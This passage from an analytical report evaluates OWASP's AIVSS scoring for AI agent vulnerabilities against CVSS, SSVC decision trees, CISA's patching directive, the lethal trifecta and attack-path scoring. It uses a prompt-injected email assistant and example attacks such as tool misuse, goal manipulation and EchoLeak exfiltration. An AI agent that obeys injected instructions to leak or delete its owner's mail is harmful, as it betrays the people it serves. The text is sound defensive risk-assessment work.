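Suppose the email assistant sends mail without approval, keeps partial logs and forgets everything after each session. Autonomy and Language then score 1. Non-determinism also scores 1 because the assistant reacts differently to the same hostile message on different days. Tools, Context, Opacity and Persistence each score 0.5, and the other three factors score 0. The factor sum is 5.0 out of 10.

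### The formula

AIVSS uses the factor sum to fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The two multipliers can take three values each:

| Multiplier | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1.00 | Attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| Threat | 0.97 (default) | Somebody has shown how to exploit it |
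| Threat | 0.50 | Nobody has reported an exploit |
| Mitigation | 1.00 (default) | Defences are absent or weak |
| Mitigation | 0.83 | Defences are incomplete or nobody has validated them |
| Mitigation | 0.67 | Defences are effective, validated and enforceable |

OWASP rates a demonstrated exploit almost as high as one used in real attacks because many attacks on agents are text, which needs no compiling, and attackers can use AI to turn a written description into a working exploit.

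In OWASP's tool misuse example, an attacker gives instructions to an agent that faces the internet, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0:

Uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.524

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.524) × 1.0 = 9.924, rounded to 9.9

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 and the factor sum is 6.5:

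Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.981

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.981) × 1.0 = 7.081, rounded to 7.1

AIVSS requires a CVSS version 4.0 score, so an assessor would have to rescore some flaws that already have a public score. Of the six main cases in the earlier table of vectors, only Cursor and Gemini CLI have a version 4.0 vector. The email assistant's flaw scores 8.7 in version 4.0 if the assistant reads mail by itself, and AIVSS raises that to 9.3, which is Critical.

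### Ten examples, seven of them Critical

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks, always with the default multipliers. Its arithmetic is correct throughout:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.5 | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (Critical) |
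| Access control violation | 8.7 (High) | 8.0 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (High) | 7.5 | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 (High) | 8.0 | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) |
| Untraceability | 5.3 (Medium) | 6.5 | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (Low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |

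The CVSS scores span 7.3 points and all four severity bands, while the AIVSS scores span 2.9 points and two bands. Three flaws are Critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS.

Amplification barely changes the order of these ten findings, although OWASP says it can significantly reshuffle rankings. Cascading failures moves above identity impersonation, the tie at the top breaks, and the other findings keep their CVSS positions. An organisation that used AIVSS to rank the ten would treat far more of them as emergencies, but in nearly the same order.

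The compression follows from the formula. With a factor sum of 9 and the default multipliers, the uplift closes 87.3% of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, however large that gap is. A flaw that CVSS rates 2.1 then reaches 9.0, which is Critical. Even a CVSS score of 0.0, which means the flaw does no damage, becomes 8.7. OWASP's reporting template accepts 0.0 as an input.

The examples make AIVSS look worse than it might in practice, because they all involve powerful agents. All of them have the maximum for Opacity and nine have the maximum for Autonomy, so these two factors barely distinguish them. For a modest agent with a factor sum of 2, the flaw rated 2.1 would rise only to 3.6 and stay Low. AIVSS can separate weak agents from powerful ones, but it is much worse at separating mild flaws from serious ones within the same powerful agent.

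CVSS may underrate agents, but a higher number of Critical ratings doesn't show that it does, because the number depends heavily on the scoring method. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares CVSS 3.1 with OWASP's older Risk Rating method on the same threats to language-model systems. The Risk Rating method produced six Critical ratings and CVSS produced none. To find out which method is more accurate, someone would have to compare the ratings with the harm that attacks actually cause.

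### The biggest uplift goes to the mildest flaw

OWASP describes an agent's capabilities as a "force multiplier", but a multiplier would add the most to the worst flaws. OWASP's formula adds only 0.5 points to tool misuse and 5.0 to goal manipulation, a less serious flaw, because the scale ends at 10 and a serious flaw already scores close to that.

OWASP replies that owners can use a large uplift to decide what to fix. If most of the score comes from the agent, patching the flaw alone won't lower the risk much, so the owner should reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory.

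This is sensible security advice, because an assistant that can't send mail to strangers is safer even against flaws nobody has discovered yet, whereas a patch fixes only one flaw. But it is a rather odd description of a vulnerability score. A complete patch removes the flaw, so there should be nothing left to score. Yet if an assessor enters a CVSS score of 0.0 for the goal manipulation example after the patch, the formula still returns 6.3, which is then a rating of the agent rather than the vulnerability.

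The score also barely falls if the owner of the email assistant follows the advice. Requiring approval for every outgoing message reduces Autonomy from 1 to 0, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 9.2 if the CVSS score stays the same. Reducing all ten factors to 0 would only bring it back to 8.7. The uplift can reflect the value of constraining an agent when the flaw is mild, but it hardly does when the flaw is serious.

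### Who counts as the user?

Both worked examples have a problem even before amplification, because they rate User Interaction as Active. For goal manipulation, OWASP's reason is that the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant. The attacker doesn't count as a user in CVSS, so the rating should be None.

Correcting the CVSS score raises it from 2.1 to 6.3. AIVSS then gives 8.6, so the uplift it adds to the CVSS score falls from 5.0 to 2.3. About half of the largest uplift in the document therefore comes from a CVSS score that was too low.

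OWASP gives no reason for rating user interaction as Active in its tool misuse scenario, where only the attacker acts. Changing the rating to None produces the same vector that Google published for Gemini CLI, which scores 10.0. Because that is already the maximum, the nine points of agent characteristics add nothing to the score.

These mistakes are in the examples, not the method, and a later version could easily fix them. But they show that AIVSS inherits every disagreement about CVSS. The uplift can make such disagreements harder to notice, since it shrinks a 4.2-point CVSS error to 1.5 points in the final score.

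### Counting the same thing more than once

OWASP tells assessors to rate harm to subsequent systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegated permissions and other agents. Much of that reach then counts again in the Tools, Identity and Multi-agent factors. In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems justifies the High ratings for subsequent systems and also helps justify the maximum for all three factors.

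Removing the three factors would lower that score only from 9.9 to 9.7, because the High damage ratings already bring the CVSS score close to 10. Double counting matters more when the CVSS score is lower, though OWASP's formula keeps the total from exceeding 10.

Human approval can lower the score three times. It can change the User Interaction rating in CVSS, reduce Autonomy, and serve as evidence for a better mitigation factor. OWASP has no rule against counting one control in all three places.

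Non-determinism can lower a CVSS 4.0 score but raises an AIVSS score. If the hostile email works only one time in five, an assessor using CVSS 4.0 has good grounds for a rating that lowers the score. Under AIVSS, the same unpredictability is a reason to raise it. Both views have some merit, since an unpredictable agent is harder both to attack and to defend reliably. OWASP says that agents require a shift from exploitability towards probability, but its AIVSS formula does not include a success rate.

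The document is also inconsistent about whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. The rubric scores what the agent can do. But in the supply chain example, Language is 0 because the attack works through code, even though the agent may well take instructions in natural language. In the impersonation example, several factors describe the attacker's deepfake system. Opacity gets the maximum because the attacker designed the deception to be hard to detect, which is unrelated to whether a defender's agent keeps good logs. An assessor who follows the rubric could therefore reach a different sum for the same flaw than one who follows the examples.

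### What strong mitigation does to the score

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor" of the calculation. The mitigation factor breaks through it. With strong mitigation, the tool misuse example becomes:

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.524) × 0.67 = 6.649, rounded to 6.6

That is 2.8 points below the CVSS score, and only Medium. With partial mitigation it is 8.2, still below the supposed floor.

It makes sense for a good defence to lower a score, and CVSS allows this through its environmental metrics. But CVSS requires an organisation to say which rating the defence changes, whereas AIVSS multiplies the whole score by a fixed number for each level of mitigation, whatever the defence does. Since the highest possible score before mitigation is 10, the maximum is 6.7 with strong mitigation and 8.3 with partial mitigation. An assessor who accepts a vendor's claim that its defences are strong therefore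 rules out a High or Critical rating before looking at the flaw.

For mild flaws, mitigation has oddly little effect on the AIVSS score. The goal manipulation example scores 4.7 even with strong mitigation, more than twice its CVSS score of 2.1. An owner with effective, validated defences would still see the flaw rated in a higher severity band under AIVSS than under CVSS alone.

OWASP chose 0.67 by consensus within the project, reasoning that no defence can fully remove the risk from an unpredictable agent. It calls the value provisional until organisations report how well mitigations work. Better data could improve the number but wouldn't solve the problem of using one number for every kind of defence.

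### The trainee and the finance director

AIVSS has no factor for whose assistant the attacker reaches or how sensitive the data is. The trainee and the finance director use the same email assistant with the same tools, so the score is 9.3 in both cases.

The Tools factor could separate them slightly. If the finance director's assistant can also submit payments, an assessor might raise Tools from 0.5 to 1, and the score would rise to 9.4. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so the extra tenth of a point shouldn't affect what the company does.

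In OWASP's impersonation example, an attacker extorts a chief executive, but the calculation doesn't take the victim's position into account. The score would still be 9.3 if the attacker had extorted a trainee and obtained data with the same CVSS rating.

A company could add the missing context by starting from a CVSS score that includes its environmental metrics. OWASP mentions those metrics once, when it describes what business stakeholders should contribute, but its formula uses the base score. The uplift would also shrink the differences that the added context makes. Only about half of any difference between two CVSS scores remains when the factor sum is 5, and about an eighth when it is 9. If the environmental metrics put the trainee four points below the finance director, AIVSS would put them about two points apart for this assistant and half a point apart for a very powerful one. Who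 uses the agent would therefore affect the score less as the agent becomes more powerful, when it seems it should affect it more.

### Adding up ratings that only have an order

The formula gives each of an agent's characteristics a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. Adding them up treats partial autonomy as exactly half as dangerous as full autonomy, and a long memory as just as dangerous as the ability to rewrite code. The values only put the characteristics in order, so they don't support either assumption.

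OWASP describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance, and tells users not to average them across findings because "averaging ordinal values produces a number that has no meaningful interpretation". But the factor sum divided by 10 is itself an average of ten ordinal values. CVSS scores are mainly a ranking too, so subtracting a CVSS score from 10 doesn't measure a real distance either.

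OWASP advises using the severity band and ignoring the decimals. That deals with small differences within a band, but the same arithmetic determines the band. In the goal manipulation example, one factor has a partial rating, which OWASP sets at 0.5. If OWASP had set it at 0.3, the order of the ratings would be the same, but the score would be 6.9 and the flaw would be Medium instead of High.

A single judgement can also change the severity rating. OWASP gives that assistant the maximum for Self-modification because it updates its own goal during the attack. Under the rubric, the maximum is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or that generate and run code, so 0.5 seems a better fit. The score would then be 6.7, again Medium. In the memory manipulation example, a small step up for Tools would raise the score from 8.9 to 9.1 and the rating from High to Critical.

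Following the advice about bands also separates the flaws into fewer levels of urgency. Seven of the ten examples would tie for most urgent and the other three would tie for second, while the CVSS bands divide the same flaws into groups of three, three, three and one. OWASP is also drafting a companion method based on SSVC, which uses decision trees instead of this kind of arithmetic.

This objection has limits, because CVSS also turned expert judgements into numbers and people find it useful. But FIRST fitted CVSS scores to experts' views of whole combinations of ratings, and OWASP doesn't report doing the same for its ten factors or their equal weights.

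OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025 about which core risks were most severe. They ranked access control violation first, with critical systems interaction and goal manipulation close behind. But goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten examples, while cascading failures, which the contributors ranked near the bottom, scores 9.4. The comparison is loose because the contributors ranked whole categories and each example is a single scenario. OWASP presents the survey as an external validation signal, but it isn't external because the contributors helped write the framework. OWASP also says the survey supports a "weighted" approach, although the formula gives all ten factors the same weight.

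### A trial on payment agents

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the best outside test so far. It uses AIVSS to rate 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard that lets shopping agents make payments for their users. Eight threats scored High in at least one of the ways a company could deploy the protocol.

To see whether other people would get the same results, the researchers had eight experts from universities and industry each rate 15 threats on the CVSS 4.0 base metrics and the ten agent factors, without calculating a score. The researchers then worked out the severity bands, which matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%.

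That is encouraging, particularly given how often assessors disagree about CVSS vectors. But several features of the trial made agreement easier:

- The bands are wide, and most of the 48 threats were below High, so two raters could disagree about several metrics and still land in the same band.
- Aviv and colleagues added rules of their own. For instance, they allowed points for Self-modification only if an agent could change its own code, prompts, configuration or policy while running, which is stricter than OWASP's examples.
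- They fixed the deployment in advance, so the raters didn't have to decide which systems the agent was connected to.

Another measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80, but with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Even perfect agreement would show only that people can apply the method consistently, not that its ratings are accurate, since people would also agree perfectly if they followed a rule to rate every flaw Critical.

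There is a more basic difficulty with using the trial as evidence for AIVSS today. The paper appeared in August 2026 but uses v0.5, whose formula was quite different. It took the average of the CVSS score and the factor sum and then applied the multipliers. Recalculating the paper's published examples with v0.8 gives these results:

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | v0.5 | v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
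| Misleading the agent before the user authorises a payment | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Reusing a payment authorisation, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Reusing a payment authorisation, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

The factor lists differ slightly, because v0.5 had goal-driven planning where v0.8 has Language, but that could change these results by 0.2 at most.

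Under v0.5, the agent factors lowered all three scores. Under v0.8, before mitigation is factored in, they can only raise a score. So the same facts about an agent could make a flaw look less severe in one draft and more severe in another. The averaging formula in v0.5 was arguably worse, since a serious flaw in a simple agent could lose nearly half its score. But we can't infer from raters' agreement on Medium and High bands under v0.5 how well they would agree under v0.8.

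Anyone who quotes an AIVSS score therefore needs to state which version of AIVSS it came from. OWASP's reporting template has a field for the version of the system being assessed but none for the AIVSS version.

### Is anyone using it?

AIVSS shows some signs of uptake, mostly close to the project. In its list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, OWASP (2025) names AIVSS among the efforts it wants to connect through a shared language. OWASP points out in the v0.8 document that this isn't independent support, because the list largely derives from AIVSS's own risk categories.

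OWASP published v0.8 of AIVSS with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, along with a mapping between AIVSS and the company's AIUC-1 framework. The mapping could bring AIVSS scores into compliance work even if few security teams choose them on their merits. Ecosyste.ms listed the project's code repository with only 52 stars and 27 forks. This doesn't suggest a large community of users, though it is weak evidence because people can calculate scores without the repository.

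OWASP says over a thousand public comments went into v0.8. But there is no set of real flaws that people outside the project have scored with the current formula, and no record of what happened afterwards.

### Keeping the factors and dropping the sum

The factor ratings are probably more useful than the number they produce, because an owner can see what to change from "acts without approval, remembers across sessions, keeps partial logs" but not from an uplift of 0.6.

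OWASP's template already stores the CVSS vector and all ten factor ratings, although the final score is meant to be the main result. A vendor could publish the vector and ratings without the combined score. For the email assistant, customers would see a CVSS-B score of 8.7 alongside ratings showing that the assistant acts alone and takes its instructions from natural language. A customer could then add what the vendor can't know, such as which mailboxes hold merger terms or payment details.

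The ratings are also useful for reviewing an agent as a whole, even when no particular flaw is being scored. OWASP recommends that a committee classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before release, and that assessors reassess it whenever it gains a new tool or memory store. A company could use the ten factors as a checklist for these reviews. If someone wants to let the email assistant submit payments, the committee can ask for human approval and better logs first, without deciding whether the change should add a tenth of a point to a score.

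## How do organisations decide which AI flaws to fix first?

A company that runs AI assistants usually has more open flaws than it has time to deal with. It can rank them by score, but it can't tell from a score of 8.7 whether to act today or wait for the next update. Some methods lead directly to a decision about a flaw, and others assess the agent itself, regardless of which flaws it has.

### A decision tree instead of a score

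Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. An assessor answers a few questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers leads to an action. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, publishes the definitions and several versions of the tree. Vendors, their customers and government agencies have different decisions to make, so each can use a different version.

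CISA's version, which it describes on its page *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, has five inputs. For the leaking email assistant, a company might fill them in like this:

| Input | Possible values | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, public proof of concept, active | Public proof of concept |
| Automatable | No, yes | Yes, if the attacker targets many owners |
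| Technical impact | Partial, total | Total, if the mailbox counts as the whole system |
| Mission prevalence | Minimal, support, essential | Minimal for the trainee, support for the finance director |
| Public well-being impact | Minimal, material, irreversible | Minimal for both |

The tree combines the last two inputs into one rating. In CERT/CC's *Dryad*, an online calculator for the tree, this rating is low only if both inputs are minimal, high if the mission is essential or the harm irreversible, and medium otherwise. The trainee's assistant is therefore rated low and the finance director's medium.

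The tree has four outcomes. SecurityWeek explains that Track means patching on the normal schedule, and Track* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. Act means also involving the organisation's leadership and fixing the flaw as soon as possible. A flaw gets Track if every input has its mildest value, and Act if every input has its worst.

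Two of SSVC's definitions suit prompt injection well. A flaw counts as having a public proof of concept if it has a "well-known method of exploitation", even if nobody has published an exploit for that product. Prompt injection is well known, so an assessor would struggle to justify rating exploitation as None. Technical impact is partial if the attacker has only an "importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control". CVSS has no such wording for attacks that work by chance. CERT/CC doesn't specify how low the chance has to be, but one success in five attempts probably isn't low enough.

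The mission and well-being inputs fit the mailbox leak less well. If the chief lawyer's assistant leaks the merger terms, all the company's functions continue and no member of the public is injured. An assessor who follows the labels closely could rate both inputs minimal, and the lawyer's assistant would then rank the same as the trainee's.

### Deadlines for US agencies

On June 10, 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to set their patching deadlines with a tree of this kind. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, describes the order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, as a move away from CVSS severity scores. It has four inputs:

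- whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of CVEs that attackers are known to have used;
- whether the affected system is publicly exposed;
- whether an attacker can automate the attack;
- whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for all 16 combinations:

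| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Partial impact | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and a forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and a forensic check |
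| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and a forensic check |

The forensic check is to find out whether an attacker has already broken in.

Suppose an agency ran the email assistant and the flaw wasn't in KEV. If the agency considers the assistant publicly exposed, the deadline is 3, 14 or 60 days, depending on the other two judgements. Whether the assistant is exposed is also debatable. CERT/CC's definition covers any asset that untrusted people can reach over a public network, wherever it is located, which seems to include an assistant on a laptop that anyone can email. But agencies also have to tag their exposed assets, and *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, from Inside Privacy, describes these as assets that outsiders can reach using a routable IP address. A laptop behind a firewall wouldn't normally have one. If the agency therefore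 decides that the assistant isn't exposed, the deadline moves to 60 days or the next major upgrade.

Assessors who disagree under CVSS about where the system ends, or whether an unreliable attack counts as automatable, will disagree about the same things when they use a decision tree, and the resulting deadline can be anything from three days to the next rebuild. The tree's advantage is that they have only four answers to compare, and everyone can see which one changed the deadline.

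The tree also has no input for mission or well-being, so the trainee and the finance director get the same deadline.

Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) reports that CISA concentrated on the edge of the network because attackers already inside mostly use weak configurations and valid credentials, not product flaws. CISA recommends hardening configurations, dividing up networks and requiring stronger logins. A hijacked assistant is similar, since it uses access its owner legitimately gave it. Restricting that access would help, but a stronger login wouldn't, because the assistant has already signed in.

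The tree reduces urgent work. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies may still struggle to fix that 1% in three days. The article also cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in KEV in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days for a full fix. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the deadlines. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch.

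These figures are for software in general. The vendor patches a hosted assistant, so a useful deadline for the customer would be one for restricting the assistant or turning it off.

### What KEV and EPSS add, and what they miss

KEV records exploitation that has already happened. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days, and the estimate changes as new evidence arrives. Help Net Security reports that Thorsten Rosendahl of the security company Cisco Talos wants organisations to consider EPSS when deciding how quickly to patch. NIST has proposed a third measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw.

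These measures can separate flaws that CVSS rates alike. If a company has two coding agents, each with a flaw that scores 9.8, and only one of the flaws is in KEV, the company should fix that one first.

KEV and EPSS cover only flaws that have a CVE. They can't help with others, such as many of OpenClaw's flaws, a leak that a vendor quietly fixes in a hosted assistant, or weaknesses in an email assistant that a company builds for itself.

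In CISA's tree, a flaw without a CVE gets a "no" for KEV, as if CISA had looked for exploitation and found none. For a publicly exposed system with an automatable flaw of partial impact, that "no" extends the deadline from 3 days to 14. The older tree's exploitation input is safer here because it accepts any credible public report of an attack.

Attacks on an assistant may also be harder to notice. A hostile email can look like ordinary mail, and the hijacked assistant uses its normal permissions. If these attacks are rarely detected, attackers could exploit a flaw for a long time before it appears in KEV.

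### A draft tree for agents

The SSVC companion that OWASP is preparing for AIVSS exists as an unfinished draft. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* still has a placeholder where the introduction should be, but its decision table is complete. The inputs are the state of exploitation, the agent's level and the systemic impact, meaning how important the systems and data are that the agent can affect:

| Agent level | Systemic impact | No known exploit | Public proof of concept | Active exploitation |
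|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Copilot | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Copilot | Critical | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Specialist | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist | Critical | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
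| Prime Mover | Contained | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Prime Mover | Significant | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Prime Mover | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

Out-of-Cycle means sooner than the regular maintenance schedule. A Copilot (here a general category, not Microsoft's product) works under human oversight and can't execute code. A Specialist has considerable autonomy within one field. A Prime Mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.

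In CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, a company can work out the level from three further ratings: how much the agent can do by itself, how far it adapts to its surroundings, and how easily people can trace its behaviour. CERT/CC recommends assessing the whole system, and reassessing it after major changes, rather than repeating the assessment for every flaw. That should save a lot of work, since one assessment of the email assistant would cover all its flaws.

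The draft avoids the arithmetic that causes problems in AIVSS. It doesn't use the AIVSS score, although OWASP says the two methods are designed to be used together.

A weakness of the draft is that only its exploitation input describes the flaw. If two flaws in an assistant both have a public proof of concept, one that lets a stranger learn the subject line of a single email gets the same outcome as one that lets the stranger take over the assistant. For a Prime Mover with critical systemic impact, every flaw is Immediate, even a trivial one with no exploit, so the agent's owner would need another way to decide which to fix first.

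The definition of contained impact also needs work. It requires that a compromise be limited to "a single user's data" and that its effect on the business be negligible. A compromise of the chief lawyer's mailbox would meet the first condition but clearly not the second.

*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a small online tool, also tries to combine the two systems. It sorts flaws first by how thoroughly the company has assessed the agent for a given type of risk, then by CVSS severity. Sorting also avoids the arithmetic, but this order is strange. A Low flaw linked to a confirmed risk comes before a Critical flaw in an agent that nobody has evaluated, so a company could move a dangerous agent down the list by not evaluating it.

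### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A company can check an agent for Willison's lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally) before anyone has found a specific flaw, whereas the methods above start from a known one. If the agent has all three, the practical advice is to remove one.

Meta has turned this into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. As Help Net Security describes it, an agent may work without human approval only if it has no more than two of the three properties.

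The email assistant has all three. Its owner can't take away the private data, because the assistant exists to handle mail. The company could limit the untrusted content by letting the assistant read only messages from colleagues, though a colleague may forward a stranger's message. The least disruptive choice is usually to stop the assistant from sending data out, or to require a person's approval before it does.

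However, the routes by which data can leave a system are easy to overlook. One could be a tool that requests web pages. Another could be a displayed reply that loads something from an outside server, as in EchoLeak, where data leaked through the way Copilot displayed its answers.

The trifecta also covers only leaks. An assistant that can delete mail but not send it has just two of the properties, but a hostile message could still make it delete five years of its owner's correspondence.

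### One hundred agents in four quadrants

The trifecta is a good design rule but a poor way to rank agents, because nearly all of them have it. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that in the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment from the second quarter of 2026, 98 of 100 commercial and publicly available agents had all three properties.

The project also rates each agent on attack surface (the ways hostile input can reach it), blast radius (what an attacker could do through it) and defences. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer for their user had the widest attack surfaces, the largest blast radii and the weakest defences. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, says employees tend to adopt these products themselves, without the checks that come with a company purchase. Only 11% of the agents were in the Fortified Leaders quadrant,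 which combines a high attack surface with strong defences. Another 40% were Exposed Giants, which accounted for 60% of the total risk.

The project's profile of Microsoft Copilot, Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Security Risks*, shows how the ratings work. Assessors rate ten attack surfaces from 0 to 4 and add a penalty where somebody has demonstrated an attack. They also rate six parts of the blast radius, such as code execution and access to credentials, and five kinds of defence. Copilot scores 5.06 out of 10 for attack surface, 1.88 out of 10 for blast radius and 7 out of 15 for defences.

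The profile mixes two products. It rates the blast radius of the free consumer version, which can't reach an organisation's mail, but its attack surface penalties include EchoLeak, a flaw in the business version. A company that pays for Copilot would see a reassuring 1.88, although EchoLeak exposed the kind of data that this score leaves out. Neelou's team advises scoring every platform twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up, and the second score is the one that matters for a buyer.

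The labels are also confusing. Copilot counts as a Fortified Leader despite earning less than half of the available points for defence. The profile marks its overall score of 1.88 as Critical but marks the same number for blast radius as Low.

One headline finding, that the ability to execute tools explains 76% of the differences in blast radius, is weaker than it sounds. Blast radius is a sum of ratings for things an agent can do with tools, such as running code and reaching the network, so much of the relationship is built into the method. Tools may still matter most, but showing that would require data on the damage from real attacks.

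Only 17% of the points for defences had independent verification, by which Neelou means evidence from public sources. Buyers can't check the other defences, though those defences may still work. The penalties for demonstrated attacks also put heavily researched products at a disadvantage. The project acknowledges this and recommends quarterly reassessment, because agents with few CVEs may not have been studied yet.

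Adversa AI, which hosts the profile, is an AI security company with an interest in showing that agents are risky. A buyer can still use the individual ratings as a decent list of questions, such as whether the vendor isolates the code an agent runs. In the project's model, documented sandboxing divides the remaining risk by about 2.6.

### Scoring a whole attack path

An attacker often needs several steps, and defending against one may help more than patching another. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) apply CVSS to whole sequences of steps in a model of a clinical assistant that answers questions from patients and staff and can read health records. They consider three possible aims for an attacker: interfering with treatment, leaking records and blocking access to them.

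Each step in an attack path gets a CVSS 3.1 exploitability value, usually borrowed from a comparable CVE. If the attacker can choose between several steps, the combined value is the maximum, because the easiest step counts. If all of the steps are necessary, it is the minimum, because the hardest step counts. The damage is added only once, at the end of the path.

For prompt injection, the attacker must first control what reaches the model. The researchers list five ways to do that, and for three of them they model a defence that lowers the value:

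| Way to reach the model | Exploitability | Defence | Value with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised user device | 3.89 | Endpoint protection | 2.22 |
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 | Strong multi-factor login | 1.23 |
| Malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Tighter role permissions | 1.23 |
| Intercepted web session | 2.22 | Not included here | 2.22 |
| Stolen access key | 2.07 | Not included here | 2.07 |

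The easiest way has a value of 3.89, and so does the injection itself. With High damage to integrity, the path scores 7.5:

Base score = 3.595 + min(3.89, 3.89) = 7.485, rounded up to 7.5

The same rules show which defences are worth buying. Multi-factor login alone changes nothing, because the attacker can still go through a compromised device. Endpoint protection alone lowers the path's score to 6.5, since the next easiest ways in have a value of 2.84. All three defences together lower it to 5.9. A list of separately scored flaws wouldn't show that multi-factor login is useless without endpoint protection.

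The model fits the email assistant badly, though. Nagaraja and Bahsi give indirect injection the same five preconditions, but a stranger can send an email without hijacking an account or a device. The company could buy all three defences and the stranger's message would still arrive. Defences against this kind of attack have to act at the injection itself or after it.

The minimum rule is also crude. It gives a path with five difficult steps the same value as a path with one, although most attackers would find the longer path harder. The values come from CVEs that resemble each step, so the path score is unreliable if the resemblance is weak. The method is most useful while a system is being designed, when the company can compare defences but there are no actual flaws to score.

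### Two assistants under six methods

Suppose the trainee's assistant can read mail but has no way at all to send information outside. The finance director's assistant reads new mail by itself and sends mail without asking. Both have the flaw that lets a stranger's message steer the assistant, and someone has published a proof of concept. The inputs are:

- **Environmental CVSS 3.1:** the base vector scored 7.5 throughout. The trainee's confidentiality rating becomes None because nothing can leave. The director's confidentiality requirement is High.
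- **Microsoft's level:** the row of the bug bar that matches what the attacker can achieve in each deployment.
- **AIVSS v0.8:** a CVSS 4.0 base score of 8.7 and the default multipliers. The factor sum is 5.0 for the director, as before. It is 3.0 for the trainee, because Autonomy and Tools fall to 0 and Language to 0.5.
- **Draft SSVC tree:** public proof of concept for both. The trainee's assistant is a Copilot with contained impact, and the director's is a Specialist with significant impact.
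- **CISA's deadline tree:** not in KEV, publicly exposed, automatable, total impact.
- **Rule of Two:** the number of the three properties each assistant has.

| Method | Trainee, read-only | Finance director, can send |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental CVSS 3.1 | 0.0 (None) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Microsoft's level | None | Critical |
| AIVSS v0.8 | 9.1 (Critical) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Draft SSVC tree | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
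| CISA's deadline tree | 3 days | 3 days |
| Rule of Two | Two properties, acceptable | Three properties, needs human approval |

The methods agree about the finance director. Each of them would have the company do something before its next regular update.

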